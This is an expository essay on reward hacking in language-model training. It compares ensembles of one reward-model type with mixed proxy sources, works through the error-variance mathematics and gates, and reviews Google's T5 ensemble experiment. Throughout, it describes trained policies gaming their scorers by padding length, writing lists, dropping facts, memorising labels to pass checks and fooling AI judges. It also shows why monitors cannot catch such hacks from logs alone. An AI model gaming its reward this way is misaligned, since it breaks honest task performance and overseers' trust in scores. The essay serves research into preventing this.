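# Mixed proxy sources versus ensembles of one model type

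## Proxy sources, shared errors and ways of combining scores

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it: the model answers a prompt, the answer is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers want answers that are true, useful and safe, but they can't measure that directly, so they score answers with a stand-in, or proxy. A *proxy source* is anything that scores an output in place of the true goal, and the *policy* is the model that developers train or select on those scores. Developers can also select without training. In *best-of-n*, they draw n answers from a finished model and keep the one that the proxy scores highest.

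Every proxy makes mistakes, and a policy that gets better at earning score also gets better at finding them. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy's score without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) opens with a boat in a racing game that ignored the track and spun in circles collecting power-ups, and gives the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In the paper's cleaning robot example, a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth one point to the owner, who asks only for the attic. The proxy then ranks a robot that cleans only the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, and the owner is a point worse off.

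Under their main theorem, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if it is constant or ranks every policy as the true reward does. The theorem covers any reward function, including a weighted sum of several sources, so mixing sources cannot make a proxy safe in this strict sense. Mixing might still shrink the error that a policy can exploit and delay when the policy reaches it.

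Gao, Schulman and Hilton located that point experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large scoring model as a "gold" standard in place of human judgement and optimized policies against smaller proxies. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It then stalled and fell while the proxy score kept rising. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition on the same pattern. It defines a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, and optimization can break that correlation.

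One defence is to average many copies of one kind of scorer so that their errors may cancel. Another is to combine different kinds of scorer, in the hope that no single exploit works on all of them. Which does better depends on how much the scorers' errors overlap and how good each scorer is.

### How the four kinds of source score and fail

A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human preferences to give answers numerical scores. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and annotators pick the better answer in each pair. The developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their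 true rewards. They then fit the network so that the differences between its scores predict the annotators' choices.

The network is trained on which answers annotators preferred, without their reasons, so it picks up whatever went along with approval in the training pairs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual features: length, an authoritative tone, neat formatting and agreement with the user. A policy can produce all of these more easily than it can produce better reasoning. The problem gets worse as the policy's answers move away from those the network was trained on, because the network then has to extrapolate. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on repairing reward models, lists specific failures on legal questions: invented cases, Latin maxims with no substance, real citations that do not support the point, and reasoning that arrives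 at the outcome the user was hoping for.

A *rule-based check* is a program that tests an output by fixed rules, for instance by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code in the answer against unit tests. A common design for mathematics, which Ackermann and colleagues describe, adds a score for using the required format to a score for being right. Such a check gives no credit for fluent prose. But it can reject a good answer because the programmer did not foresee its form (there are many ways to write the same fraction), and it can accept a bad one that happens to satisfy the rules. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, retell a case in which a check accepted bad answers. The task was to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained against the check often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, and they passed because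 the check tested only whether those labels were right. Most checks also test only the end of an answer, so a lucky guess with made-up working scores the same as a derivation.

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's output, often using the correct answer or a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. Judges can grade things that rules cannot, such as a proof or the clarity of an explanation, but they have the blind spots of the underlying model. Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems, using a model three times its size as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answer, the trained model learned to hack the judge, and its true reward collapsed.

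That judge was weak by 2026 standards, and stronger ones do far better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three frontier models from different developers agreed with medical and scientific graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another. The paper still used this panel only as a stronger reference, not as ground truth.

*Sampled human review* means people grading a small random share of outputs. It costs the most per answer, but for many tasks it comes closest to the goal, which is what people would want on reflection. Reviewers disagree with each other, so part of any human score is noise. They also approve of answers for poor reasons, and the biases that Wang and colleagues find in reward models began as habits of annotators. A small sample can miss rare hacks. If reviewers grade 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and 100 of the 100,000 contain a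 certain hack, they will see it once on average, with about a 37% chance of missing it entirely.

In theory, the four kinds of proxy fail on different things, which is the argument for mixing them, but their errors can also overlap. A reward model learns from human choices, and an AI judge learns from human text and usually from human preferences too. A fluent, confident, wrong answer could plausibly get past a reward model, an AI judge and a tired reviewer. Fluent writing doesn't affect a rule-based check, but such checks are only available where a rule can decide the result.

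### What averaging removes

An *ensemble of one model type* is a set of scorers with the same architecture that differ only in random seed or data sample. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models instead of the usual one and compared ways of combining their scores. A *mixed set of sources* combines different kinds of scorers into one training or selection signal. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in their survey of training methods, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The developers of QwQ combined checks for mathematics and code with general reward models, and the developers of Kimi k1.5 added together verifiable rewards, learned reward models and a term for length. Panels of one kind of scorer drawn from different *model families* fall between an ensemble and a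 mixed set. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base architecture or training line.

The same error model fits all of these. Write the score that source j gives an answer as

score = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the *shared error*, the part of the scoring error that all sources have in common, and u_j is the *source-specific error*, the part peculiar to source j. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a paper of August 2026, work with a slightly more general version and attach two conditions to it. The sources must share a scale, which takes calibration, since a pass/fail result from a unit test and an open-ended number from a reward model are not comparable as they come. And the errors in question are those that vary from answer to answer. A judge that is generous to every answer about cooking inflates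 the scores on a cooking question without changing which answer wins, so selection does not suffer. A judge that is generous only to long answers about cooking does change the winner.

Now suppose that each source's total error, c + u_j, has variance s², and that the errors of any two sources have correlation r. Average J sources with equal weights. The error of the average is the sum of the J errors divided by J, and the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances in it. There are J variances, each equal to s², and J(J−1) ordered pairs of different sources, each with covariance r·s². Dividing by J² gives

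variance of the average = [J·s² + J(J−1)·r·s²] / J² = s²(1/J + r(J−1)/J).

As J grows, the first term goes to zero and the second goes to r·s². If shared and source-specific errors are independent of each other, r·s² is the variance of the shared error c, and (1−r)·s² is the variance of the source-specific error u. The variance of the averaged error is then Var(c) + Var(u)/J, so averaging over more sources reduces only the source-specific part.

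The formula is an old one that survey statisticians call the design effect, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim it is new. It also gives the effective number of sources, J/(1 + (J−1)r), which is how many fully independent sources would do as well as the J correlated ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) contains the same expression for a panel of AI judges.

Some invented but plausible numbers show how the formula behaves. Set one source's error variance to 1.

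| Sources averaged | Error variance left | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Five copies, r = 0.7 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited copies, r = 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Two equally good unlike sources, r = 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Two unlike sources, the second with four times the variance, equal weights | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| The same two, best weights | 0.91 | 1.1 |

If all scores have equal error variance, averaging five copies whose errors correlate at r = 0.7 leaves 1/5 + 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.76 of the error variance of a single score. Averaging two unlike sources with r = 0.2 leaves 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.60. This is less than any number of copies can achieve, since their average never falls below 0.70.

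That result depends on the two unlike sources being equally good. Suppose the second source has four times the error variance of the first, which makes its typical error twice as large, and r stays at 0.2. The covariance is then 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.4, and equal weights give an error variance of (1 + 4 + 2 × 0.4)/4 = 1.45, which is worse than the first source alone. The best weights, about 86% on the good source and 14% on the poor one, reduce it to 0.91, but this is still higher than the 0.76 from the five copies.

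Adding a different source helps only if it is good enough. In this example, with the best weights, adding the second source beats using the five copies as long as its error variance is below about 1.8 times the first source's. With equal weights, the limit is about 1.5 times. Correlation between the sources' errors changes these limits. If a source has twice the typical error of the good source and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, its best weight is zero, and at higher correlations it is negative.

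Calculating the best weights also requires each source's error variance and all the correlations between errors, and estimating those requires a fair number of answers whose true quality is known. Afrin and Shihab tested whether this is worth the effort in a small experiment with five reward models and 120 school mathematics problems, each with 32 candidate answers. They compared six rules for picking an answer, including the plain average, the single best model, the lowest score and weights fitted to the estimated error covariances. No rule picked reliably better answers than the plain average. But their answer generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could hardly have detected a modest advantage.

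Their other audit measured four reward models from three model families and found them equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula, that implies an average error correlation of about 0.56, closer to the invented value for copies than to the one for unlike sources. They measured error against a learned model outside the ensemble, and any mistake that model makes looks like a mistake all four models share. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the true correlation is somewhat lower than 0.56, and the four models are worth somewhat more than 1.5 independent ones.

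### Disagreement and the error it misses

It is tempting to look for a proxy's weak spots in the places where the sources disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried a rule of this sort, which subtracts a penalty from the average score in proportion to the spread of the scores. The error model shows what the spread contains. Define disagreement as the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. Both q and c are the same in every score, so both drop out of every difference, and only the u's remain. On average, disagreement comes to

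s²(1−r)(J−1)/J.

Disagreement is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the five copies and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the two equally good unlike sources. Disagreement and the variance left after averaging add up to s², which is 1, so the variance left is 0.76 for the copies and 0.60 for the unlike sources. The unlike sources disagree more but give the better average, so low disagreement is not a reliable sign of a good average.

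We can't calculate the error that remains after averaging from disagreement alone. Subtracting disagreement from s² would give that error, but s² is the variance of each source's error around true quality, which nobody knows. Suppose five sources have a disagreement of 0.24. They may be the copies above, with s² = 1 and r = 0.7, in which case their average has an error variance of 0.76. Or they may be five much better sources with s² = 0.3 and fully independent errors, in which case disagreement is again 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, but the average has an error variance of 0.06.

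Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this result in a few lines. Let h be any function that gives each answer a number and averages zero over the candidate answers. Suppose that in a second world, each answer's true quality is q + h instead of q, and every source's error is lower by h. Each source's score is then (q + h) + (error − h) = q + error, the same as in the first world. The differences between sources are also the same, because h was subtracted from every error, but the error of the average is lower by h. Since the two worlds produce identical scores, no statistic computed from the scores can be used to determine which world is the real one.

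Flattery is a concrete example of h. Suppose all sources score flattering answers one point above equally good plain ones. If flattery is worthless, every source makes the same one-point mistake. If people really are a point better off for being flattered, the sources are right. The scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more scores, or adding sources that favor flattery by the same amount, does not help. Telling the cases apart requires either an outside anchor, meaning a measurement of quality that does not come from the sources being audited, or an assumption about the form of the shared error. Some statistical methods take the second approach, treating shared bias as a hidden variable and estimating it without any correct answers, but their conclusions are only as good as the assumption.

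Moya and colleagues prove a closely related result for rule-based checks. They assume a check that never rejects a correct answer but may accept wrong ones, and a monitor with access to everything training produces, including prompts, answers, pass/fail labels, and the policy's parameters and gradients. This record does not include which accepted answers are correct, so it is the same whether the check makes no mistakes or many. The monitor's rate of catching hacks therefore equals its rate of false alarms, even when it is given that hacks exist. For any accepted answer, some assignment of right and wrong fits the record but makes the monitor's verdict on that answer wrong at least half the time. No adjustment to training that relies on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers, because swapping the hacks with the correct answers would leave the record unchanged.

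This result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible assignment, and a developer who knows something about how policies cheat can rule some assignments out. Still, it shows that logging alone is not enough to reveal the errors.

### What search does to the remaining error

A small error variance is harmless for a randomly chosen answer, but it can matter when a developer draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner tends to have high quality, a large error in its favor, or both, and the largest such error among the answers grows as K increases.

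Afrin and Shihab bound the effect. Let v be the variance of the error of the average, the quantity in the table. Assume the errors have thin tails, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as they would be under a bell curve with variance v. Then the amount by which the winning answer's score overstates its quality is, on average, at most

√(2v·log K),

apart from any constant offset for the prompt, with log the natural logarithm. The proof is short. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error among K candidates is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. The first term is the price of taking the largest of K and the second comes from the thin tails. Choosing λ = √(2·log K / v) makes the sum as small as possible, and the sum is then √(2v·log K). A similar argument shows that the quality lost, compared with the best answer among the K, is on average at most twice that amount.

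With K = 32, the bound is 2.63 for a single source, 2.30 for the five copies and 2.04 for the two equally good unlike sources, in units of one source's typical error. A single source would reach the five copies' bound with about 14 candidates and the two unlike sources' bound with 8. The bounds grow slowly with K, rising by a factor of 1.41 from 32 candidates to 1,024. They keep growing as K increases, however, whereas adding more copies eventually stops helping.

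In the audit of four reward models, which used 32 candidates per prompt from one small generator, the overstatement fell by about a third, from 1.19 with one model to 0.80 with four. The quality lost relative to the best candidate fell by only a tenth, from 1.80 to 1.62. These figures compare one particular model with one particular panel, but Afrin and Shihab's more careful comparison, which averaged over all possible panels, still found that five models chose better answers than one. The margin was small (0.028 on a scale where a correct answer counts 1, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.058). Averaging seems to reduce overstatement more than it improves the choice of answers.

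The bound assumes that errors have thin tails, which is doubtful under reward hacking. A loophole that appears in one of ten thousand answers and earns the maximum score barely changes the variance, but the search selects it whenever it appears. The bound also covers K answers drawn from a fixed distribution. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors stay as well behaved after each adaptation. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the proxy over thousands of steps, and Afrin and Shihab exclude that case when the condition fails. The formula is a guide to best-of-n, but it may be too optimistic for training.

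The amount of preference data also limits how much true reward a policy can gain from a proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models this gain for a proxy based on M preference comparisons and finds that it is at most proportional to √(min(D, log M)), where D is how far the policy may move from its starting point and a constant inside the logarithm is left out. The formula fitted well in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human annotators, small reward models as proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. Letting the policy move further raises the bound until D reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons raise it, and very slowly, because it grows with the square root of a logarithm.

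This upper limit applies to any proxy built from the comparisons. Within this model, five reward models trained on the same comparisons therefore have the same limit as one very good reward model. An ensemble can get closer to the limit but cannot raise it. A source that draws on something other than those comparisons, such as an answer key, is not subject to it. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to prefer a mixture, but it applies only to sources that bring in new information.

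### Averages and gates

In an average, a high score from one source can make up for a low score from another. Suppose one source mistakenly gives a worthless answer 4, a second correctly gives it 0, and both give an honest answer 1. The worthless answer then has the higher average, 2 to 1. Coste, Anwar and colleagues point out that averaging an ensemble of reward models does not stop a policy from exploiting one member that overrates an answer. Their alternative, *worst-case optimization*, uses the lowest score in the ensemble, which here ranks the honest answer higher, 1 to 0. The lowest score overrates an answer only if every member does.

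A *gate* applies the same idea to pass/fail checks. An output must pass every check, so a high score can't make up for a failure. This suits a mixed set, because a unit test and an AI judge need no common scale if each only passes or fails the output. A gate also avoids the weights that an average needs and nobody knows how to set. None of these methods removes the shared error c. The lowest of several scores q + c + u_j is q + c plus the lowest u_j, and a penalty for disagreement also leaves c in place. In a gate, an error that raises every source's score can push an output over every threshold.

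The gain from a gate again depends on how much the checks' mistakes overlap. Suppose two checks each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, a bad answer gets past both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the second check accepts half of the bad answers that fooled the first, that rises to 10% × 50% = 5%, so adding the second check halves the errors instead of cutting them tenfold. Yet the correlation between the two checks' mistakes is only about 0.44, which many people would call moderate. Independence is a poor default assumption for AI judges in particular. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three frontier judges from different providers made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

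With three or more checks, pairwise figures don't determine how often all the checks fail together. If three checks each accept 10% of bad answers, and any two of them both accept 5%, the share that all three accept can be anything from zero, if each pair has its own separate blind spot, to 5%, if all three have the same one. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 proof of the general result by Josef Chen, and say their own variance formula is not meant for working out this joint rate. A developer who wants to know how a three-check gate performs has to count the bad answers that all three accept.

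Gates also reject good answers. If two checks independently reject 5% of good answers each, the gate rejects 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them. With five such checks, it rejects about 23%. If two checks reject the same good answers, the gate rejects only 5%. Correlated mistakes therefore reduce the loss of good answers, but they also let more bad answers through.

Of 1,000 answers, half of them good, one check accepts 475 good and 50 bad, so 9.5% of the answers it accepts are bad. The gate with independent errors accepts 451 good and 5 bad, or 1.1% bad. If the second check accepts half of the bad answers that the first accepted, the gate accepts 451 good and 25 bad, or 5.3% bad. Whether the drop from 9.5% to 5.3% is worth losing 24 good answers depends on the task, but it probably is for code that will run in a hospital.

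These percentages describe a policy that has not yet trained against the gate. Moya and colleagues work out how they change during training, for a single fixed check and an idealized, noise-free form of training. A gate counts as a single check because it returns one verdict. The reward depends only on the total share of accepted answers, good and bad, so training raises that total whatever the mix. The share of bad answers among the accepted depends partly on its current size, because the more of the accepted answers are hacks, the more of the push in each training step comes from hacks. It also depends on whether the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones favour hacks over correct answers. If they do, the share grows. If they work strongly against hacks, it can shrink. A gate that starts training at 5.3% rather than 1.1% therefore starts with a stronger push toward hacks,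 and it can get worse while the acceptance rate, the only number the developer sees, goes up.

A strict gate can also hinder training for a reason unrelated to errors. Several current algorithms grade each answer relative to the others in a small group for the same prompt. Shen and colleagues describe what happens when all answers in a group receive the same reward: the differences are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Each check added to a gate makes it more likely that a whole group will fail on a hard prompt. An average of graded scores still ranks the failed answers, so the policy can keep learning, though it may learn the wrong thing if a source has a blind spot.

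## Five copies of one architecture: the T5 reward model experiment

By the variance formula, averaging cannot remove the error that all members of an ensemble share, but the formula doesn't determine how large that error is in real reward models. In December 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google partly addressed this question in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 225 reward models that differed, within each task and size, only in their random seeds, and tested how well groups of five resisted reward hacking.

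### A suspicion about shared pretraining

The experiment followed up an idea for spending less on annotators from Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They estimated that 100,000 human comparisons take over four years of full-time work, so a developer would like to pay only for the informative ones. If several reward models disagree about a pair of answers, a human label for that pair should improve them more than a label for a pair on which they agree.

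Gleave and Irving made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on its own random half of the comparisons. They used this ensemble to choose 4,096 pairs of summaries for labelling, and these pairs worked no better than randomly chosen ones.

To find out why, they replaced the human labels with labels from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the correct probability for every pair, so they could check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and even the higher figure explains only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Ensembles had a better record in areas where researchers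 trained every network from scratch. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead of one, but few developers would do that just to get a better reward model.

### How the Google experiment worked

T5 is a family of language models that Google released in 2019. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model's random seed determined its starting weights and which text it was trained on, since no model was trained on the whole corpus. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

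From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* come from five separately pretrained models. The members of a *finetune ensemble* come from one pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

Two of the three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and writing a helpful assistant's next reply in a conversation, used human preferences. The third was summarizing news articles without contradicting them, and its reward model was a classifier that scored whether a summary followed from its article.

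The team optimized against the reward models in two ways. In best-of-n, they drew up to 64 summaries or 32 replies per prompt. In reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further from that starting point. They trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, roughly until it stopped improving, to compare policies that had moved different distances.

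Two evaluators graded the results. One was a larger reward model, fine-tuned from T5-XXL on the same preference data. The other was PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen that data. The team prompted PaLM 2 to pick the better of two answers, sampled eight verdicts with the pair in each order, and took the majority. The main measure was the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the evaluator rated the optimized answer above the starting model's.

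### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The 25 reward models for a task performed almost identically on held-out comparisons from the original data. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries agreed with the human choice 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected.

When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its pick an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary summary. Other reward models built from the same pretrained model gave the pick 2.63, and those built from different pretrained models gave it 2.35.

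We can use these numbers to split up the apparent gain of 2.21. Suppose a reward model's error is the sum of a part due to its fine-tuning seed, a part due to its pretraining seed, and a part that all T5 reward models share. Changing only the fine-tuning seed lowers the score by 0.25, so 0.25 of the gain was error from the fine-tuning seed. Changing the pretraining seed as well lowers it by another 0.28, which was error from the pretraining seed. The remaining 1.68 is real improvement plus any error that all T5 reward models share, and comparing T5 reward models with each other can't separate the two.

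A finetune ensemble can therefore shrink only the fine-tuning part (0.25), while a pretrain ensemble can also shrink the pretraining part (0.28). At the smaller sizes, the pretraining part was more than twice the fine-tuning part (0.40 against 0.16 at 770 million parameters, and 0.21 against 0.08 at 220 million). For conversations at the largest size, the fine-tuning part was larger (0.20 against 0.13), so separate pretraining should help less there.

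The best-of-n win rates fit this account. The table gives them for plain averaging, with the T5-XXL evaluator as referee.

| Task and reward model size | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
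| Conversation, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversation, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversation, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries at the largest size, the optimized answer failed to win on 14.7% of prompts with a single reward model, 12.7% with the finetune ensemble, and 10% with the pretrain ensemble. Using a larger reward model helped about as much as using an ensemble. Five 770-million-parameter models, which together have more parameters than one 3-billion-parameter model, had about the same win rate on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and a slightly higher one on conversations (79.2% against 77.9%).

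The rule for combining the scores mattered less than the choice of members. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the lowest score, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules were slightly better only for summarization with the smaller reward models.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. The next table shows the T5-XXL evaluator's average score on the conversation task, with 220-million-parameter reward models and plain averaging. The penalty gets weaker from top to bottom, so the policy moves further from its starting point.

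| Weight of the KL penalty | One reward model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the strongest of these penalties, an ensemble brings little benefit. With the weakest, the policy trained on the single reward model did terribly, the finetune ensemble did little better, and the pretrain ensemble lost less than a third of its best score. Separate pretraining delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both ensembles were still improving at a weight of 0.01, the weakest penalty the team tried, while the single model had started to decline.

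These scores may be too high for all three methods, because the T5-XXL evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and may share their mistakes. With PaLM 2 as the evaluator, the reinforcement learning runs showed more hacking, and win rates fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In best-of-n, single reward models also did significantly worse than ensembles under PaLM 2, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on conversations.

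Afrin and Shihab later proved that two outside anchors are enough to recover the true pattern of errors if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the models being tested. T5-XXL does not meet that condition. PaLM 2 comes closer, but it is still a language model from the same company.

### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

The win rates measure only how much ensembles help on average, so Eisenstein and colleagues also looked through the trained policies' outputs for habits absent from both the starting model and the preference data. They found five, and tracked them while training policies against a pretrain ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and against each of its members alone.

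In the conversation task, the policy started to answer in lists. In the preference data, about 8% of both the answers annotators preferred and those they rejected were lists. By the end of training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the amount of text copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, but even the summaries they preferred were much shorter than those the policy ended up writing.

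Training for factual consistency instead made the summaries of news articles shorter, and they left out more and more of the numbers. This happened with every member of the ensemble.

Lists are the weakest example of an error that all members share. Only three of the five reward models, when used alone, pushed the policy to write lists about 50% of the time, so the other two evidently gave lists lower scores. The ensemble averaged the scores, and three high scores can raise an average. Taking the lowest score might have limited the lists, but the team tracked these habits only for the average.

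The missing numbers are a different kind of problem. A short, vague summary does contradict its article less often, so the classifiers may have scored contradiction correctly. But they measured only contradiction, and adding five more classifiers would not change that. This probably explains why ensembles helped so little on this task and why separate pretraining made hardly any difference. A source that scored how much of the article a summary covers would have penalized short, vague summaries. This is a good argument for mixing sources, although Eisenstein and colleagues did not test it.

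### Why the members go wrong together

A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores outputs far from the preference data. All 25 reward models for a task had the same architecture, preference comparisons, and pretraining corpus, so they are likely to extrapolate in similar ways.

A made-up example shows why combining their scores doesn't help much. Suppose annotators slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every 100 extra characters. In the preference data, the better summary is typically 20 characters longer. For that difference, the models add 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. This bonus is small and might be deserved.

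Now the policy learns to write summaries that are 200 characters longer, and the extra text is worthless. The average bonus is 2.0 points, all of it error, and even the lowest score includes a bonus of 1.6. The standard deviation has grown to 0.28, so subtracting it from the mean leaves 1.72. Disagreement and the bonus both grew by a factor of ten. To remove the incentive to write more, the developer would have to subtract about seven standard deviations, which would also wipe out the reward for many good answers.

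Coste, Anwar and colleagues penalize the variance, which grows with the square of the extra length, so the penalty eventually exceeds the bonus. With the weight of 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n, the penalized score in this example rises until the summary is 5,000 characters too long.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures in a similar way. Earlier research had shown that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but are overconfident far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a policy away from that boundary, into regions where every reward model gives high scores for the same wrong reason.

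Separately pretrained models still have a lot in common, and the experiment didn't vary the preference data. Different data may not be enough by itself either. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimized a policy against one and measured it with the other. The two scores still diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both reward models shared the same pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues think the gap understated the hacking.

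### Why an earlier study was more optimistic

Two months before the Google paper, Coste, Anwar and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that cautious ways of combining scores "practically" eliminate overoptimization. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, they replaced human annotators with a gold model, which had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. In one version of the experiment, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. The five members of each ensemble differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

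In best-of-n, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher when some labels were flipped. The team drew as many as 12,500 answers per prompt and saw no overoptimization when they used the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when some labels were flipped.

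In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss in performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and performance suffered.

The Google team's ensembles were more diverse and still did worse, so diversity can't explain the difference. I think the difference comes at least largely from how the studies define error. The earlier study treats the gold model's score as the truth, so if the gold model overrates long answers, long answers are good by definition, and a policy that writes them isn't reward hacking. The small reward models can be wrong only where they depart from the gold model, either because they are too small to copy it or because of the flipped labels.

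Random flips weaken every trend in the labels without creating new ones, so they don't teach five reward models to overrate the same feature. The members' scores differed much more at the start when the labels were noisy, which suggests that the noise led different members to different mistakes. Averaging and disagreement penalties handle such mistakes well. Human annotators also make mistakes in a consistent direction, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn those.

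The size of the reward models also matters. The main results of Coste and colleagues use models with 44 million parameters, a fifth of the size of Google's smallest. Small models trained on noisy labels disagree a lot, so a penalty for disagreement has more effect. This fits Google's finding that cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on summaries. Size can't be the full explanation, because the cautious rules still beat a single model at 1.3 billion parameters.

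The two studies' results agree more on reinforcement learning than on best-of-n. Best-of-n can only select answers that the starting model is already reasonably likely to write, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers it would almost never write. In both studies, ensembles reduced hacking in reinforcement learning, but a KL penalty was still necessary in at least some settings. Google's less encouraging result is the better guide for developers who train on human labels.

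Gleave and Irving's negative result is compatible with both, because they tested whether disagreement shows where an ensemble is wrong. An ensemble's average can be better than its members even if their disagreement predicts its mistakes poorly. Google's results also support Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining, though separate pretraining only partly solved the problem.

### Ensembles of one model type since 2023

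Later work has not overturned the Google result. Much of it has focused on reducing the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), for example, puts three scoring heads on one shared model. Sharing a model reduces the diversity that helped most in the T5 experiment.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that ten reward models trained on the same data often gave the same answer very different scores. Each was a scoring head with 2,048 trainable weights on the same frozen 2-billion-parameter model, so their disagreement can't reveal the shared model's errors.

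They used the disagreement to hold the policy closer to its starting point on answers where the heads' scores varied most. They trained 80 small policies with this method and 80 without it, and graded them with a larger reward model. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, but the average score did not change significantly (0.34 against 0.31). The gain in reliability is valuable to a developer who can afford only one training run.

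*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared two kinds of ensemble that need little compute with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. One ensemble used several scoring heads on a frozen model, and the other several sets of small add-on weights. A method scored well if it was confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. No method was best in every setting, but a single scoring head with a statistical estimate of its own uncertainty was best in most. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the method. The methods that kept the model frozen did much better when it had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

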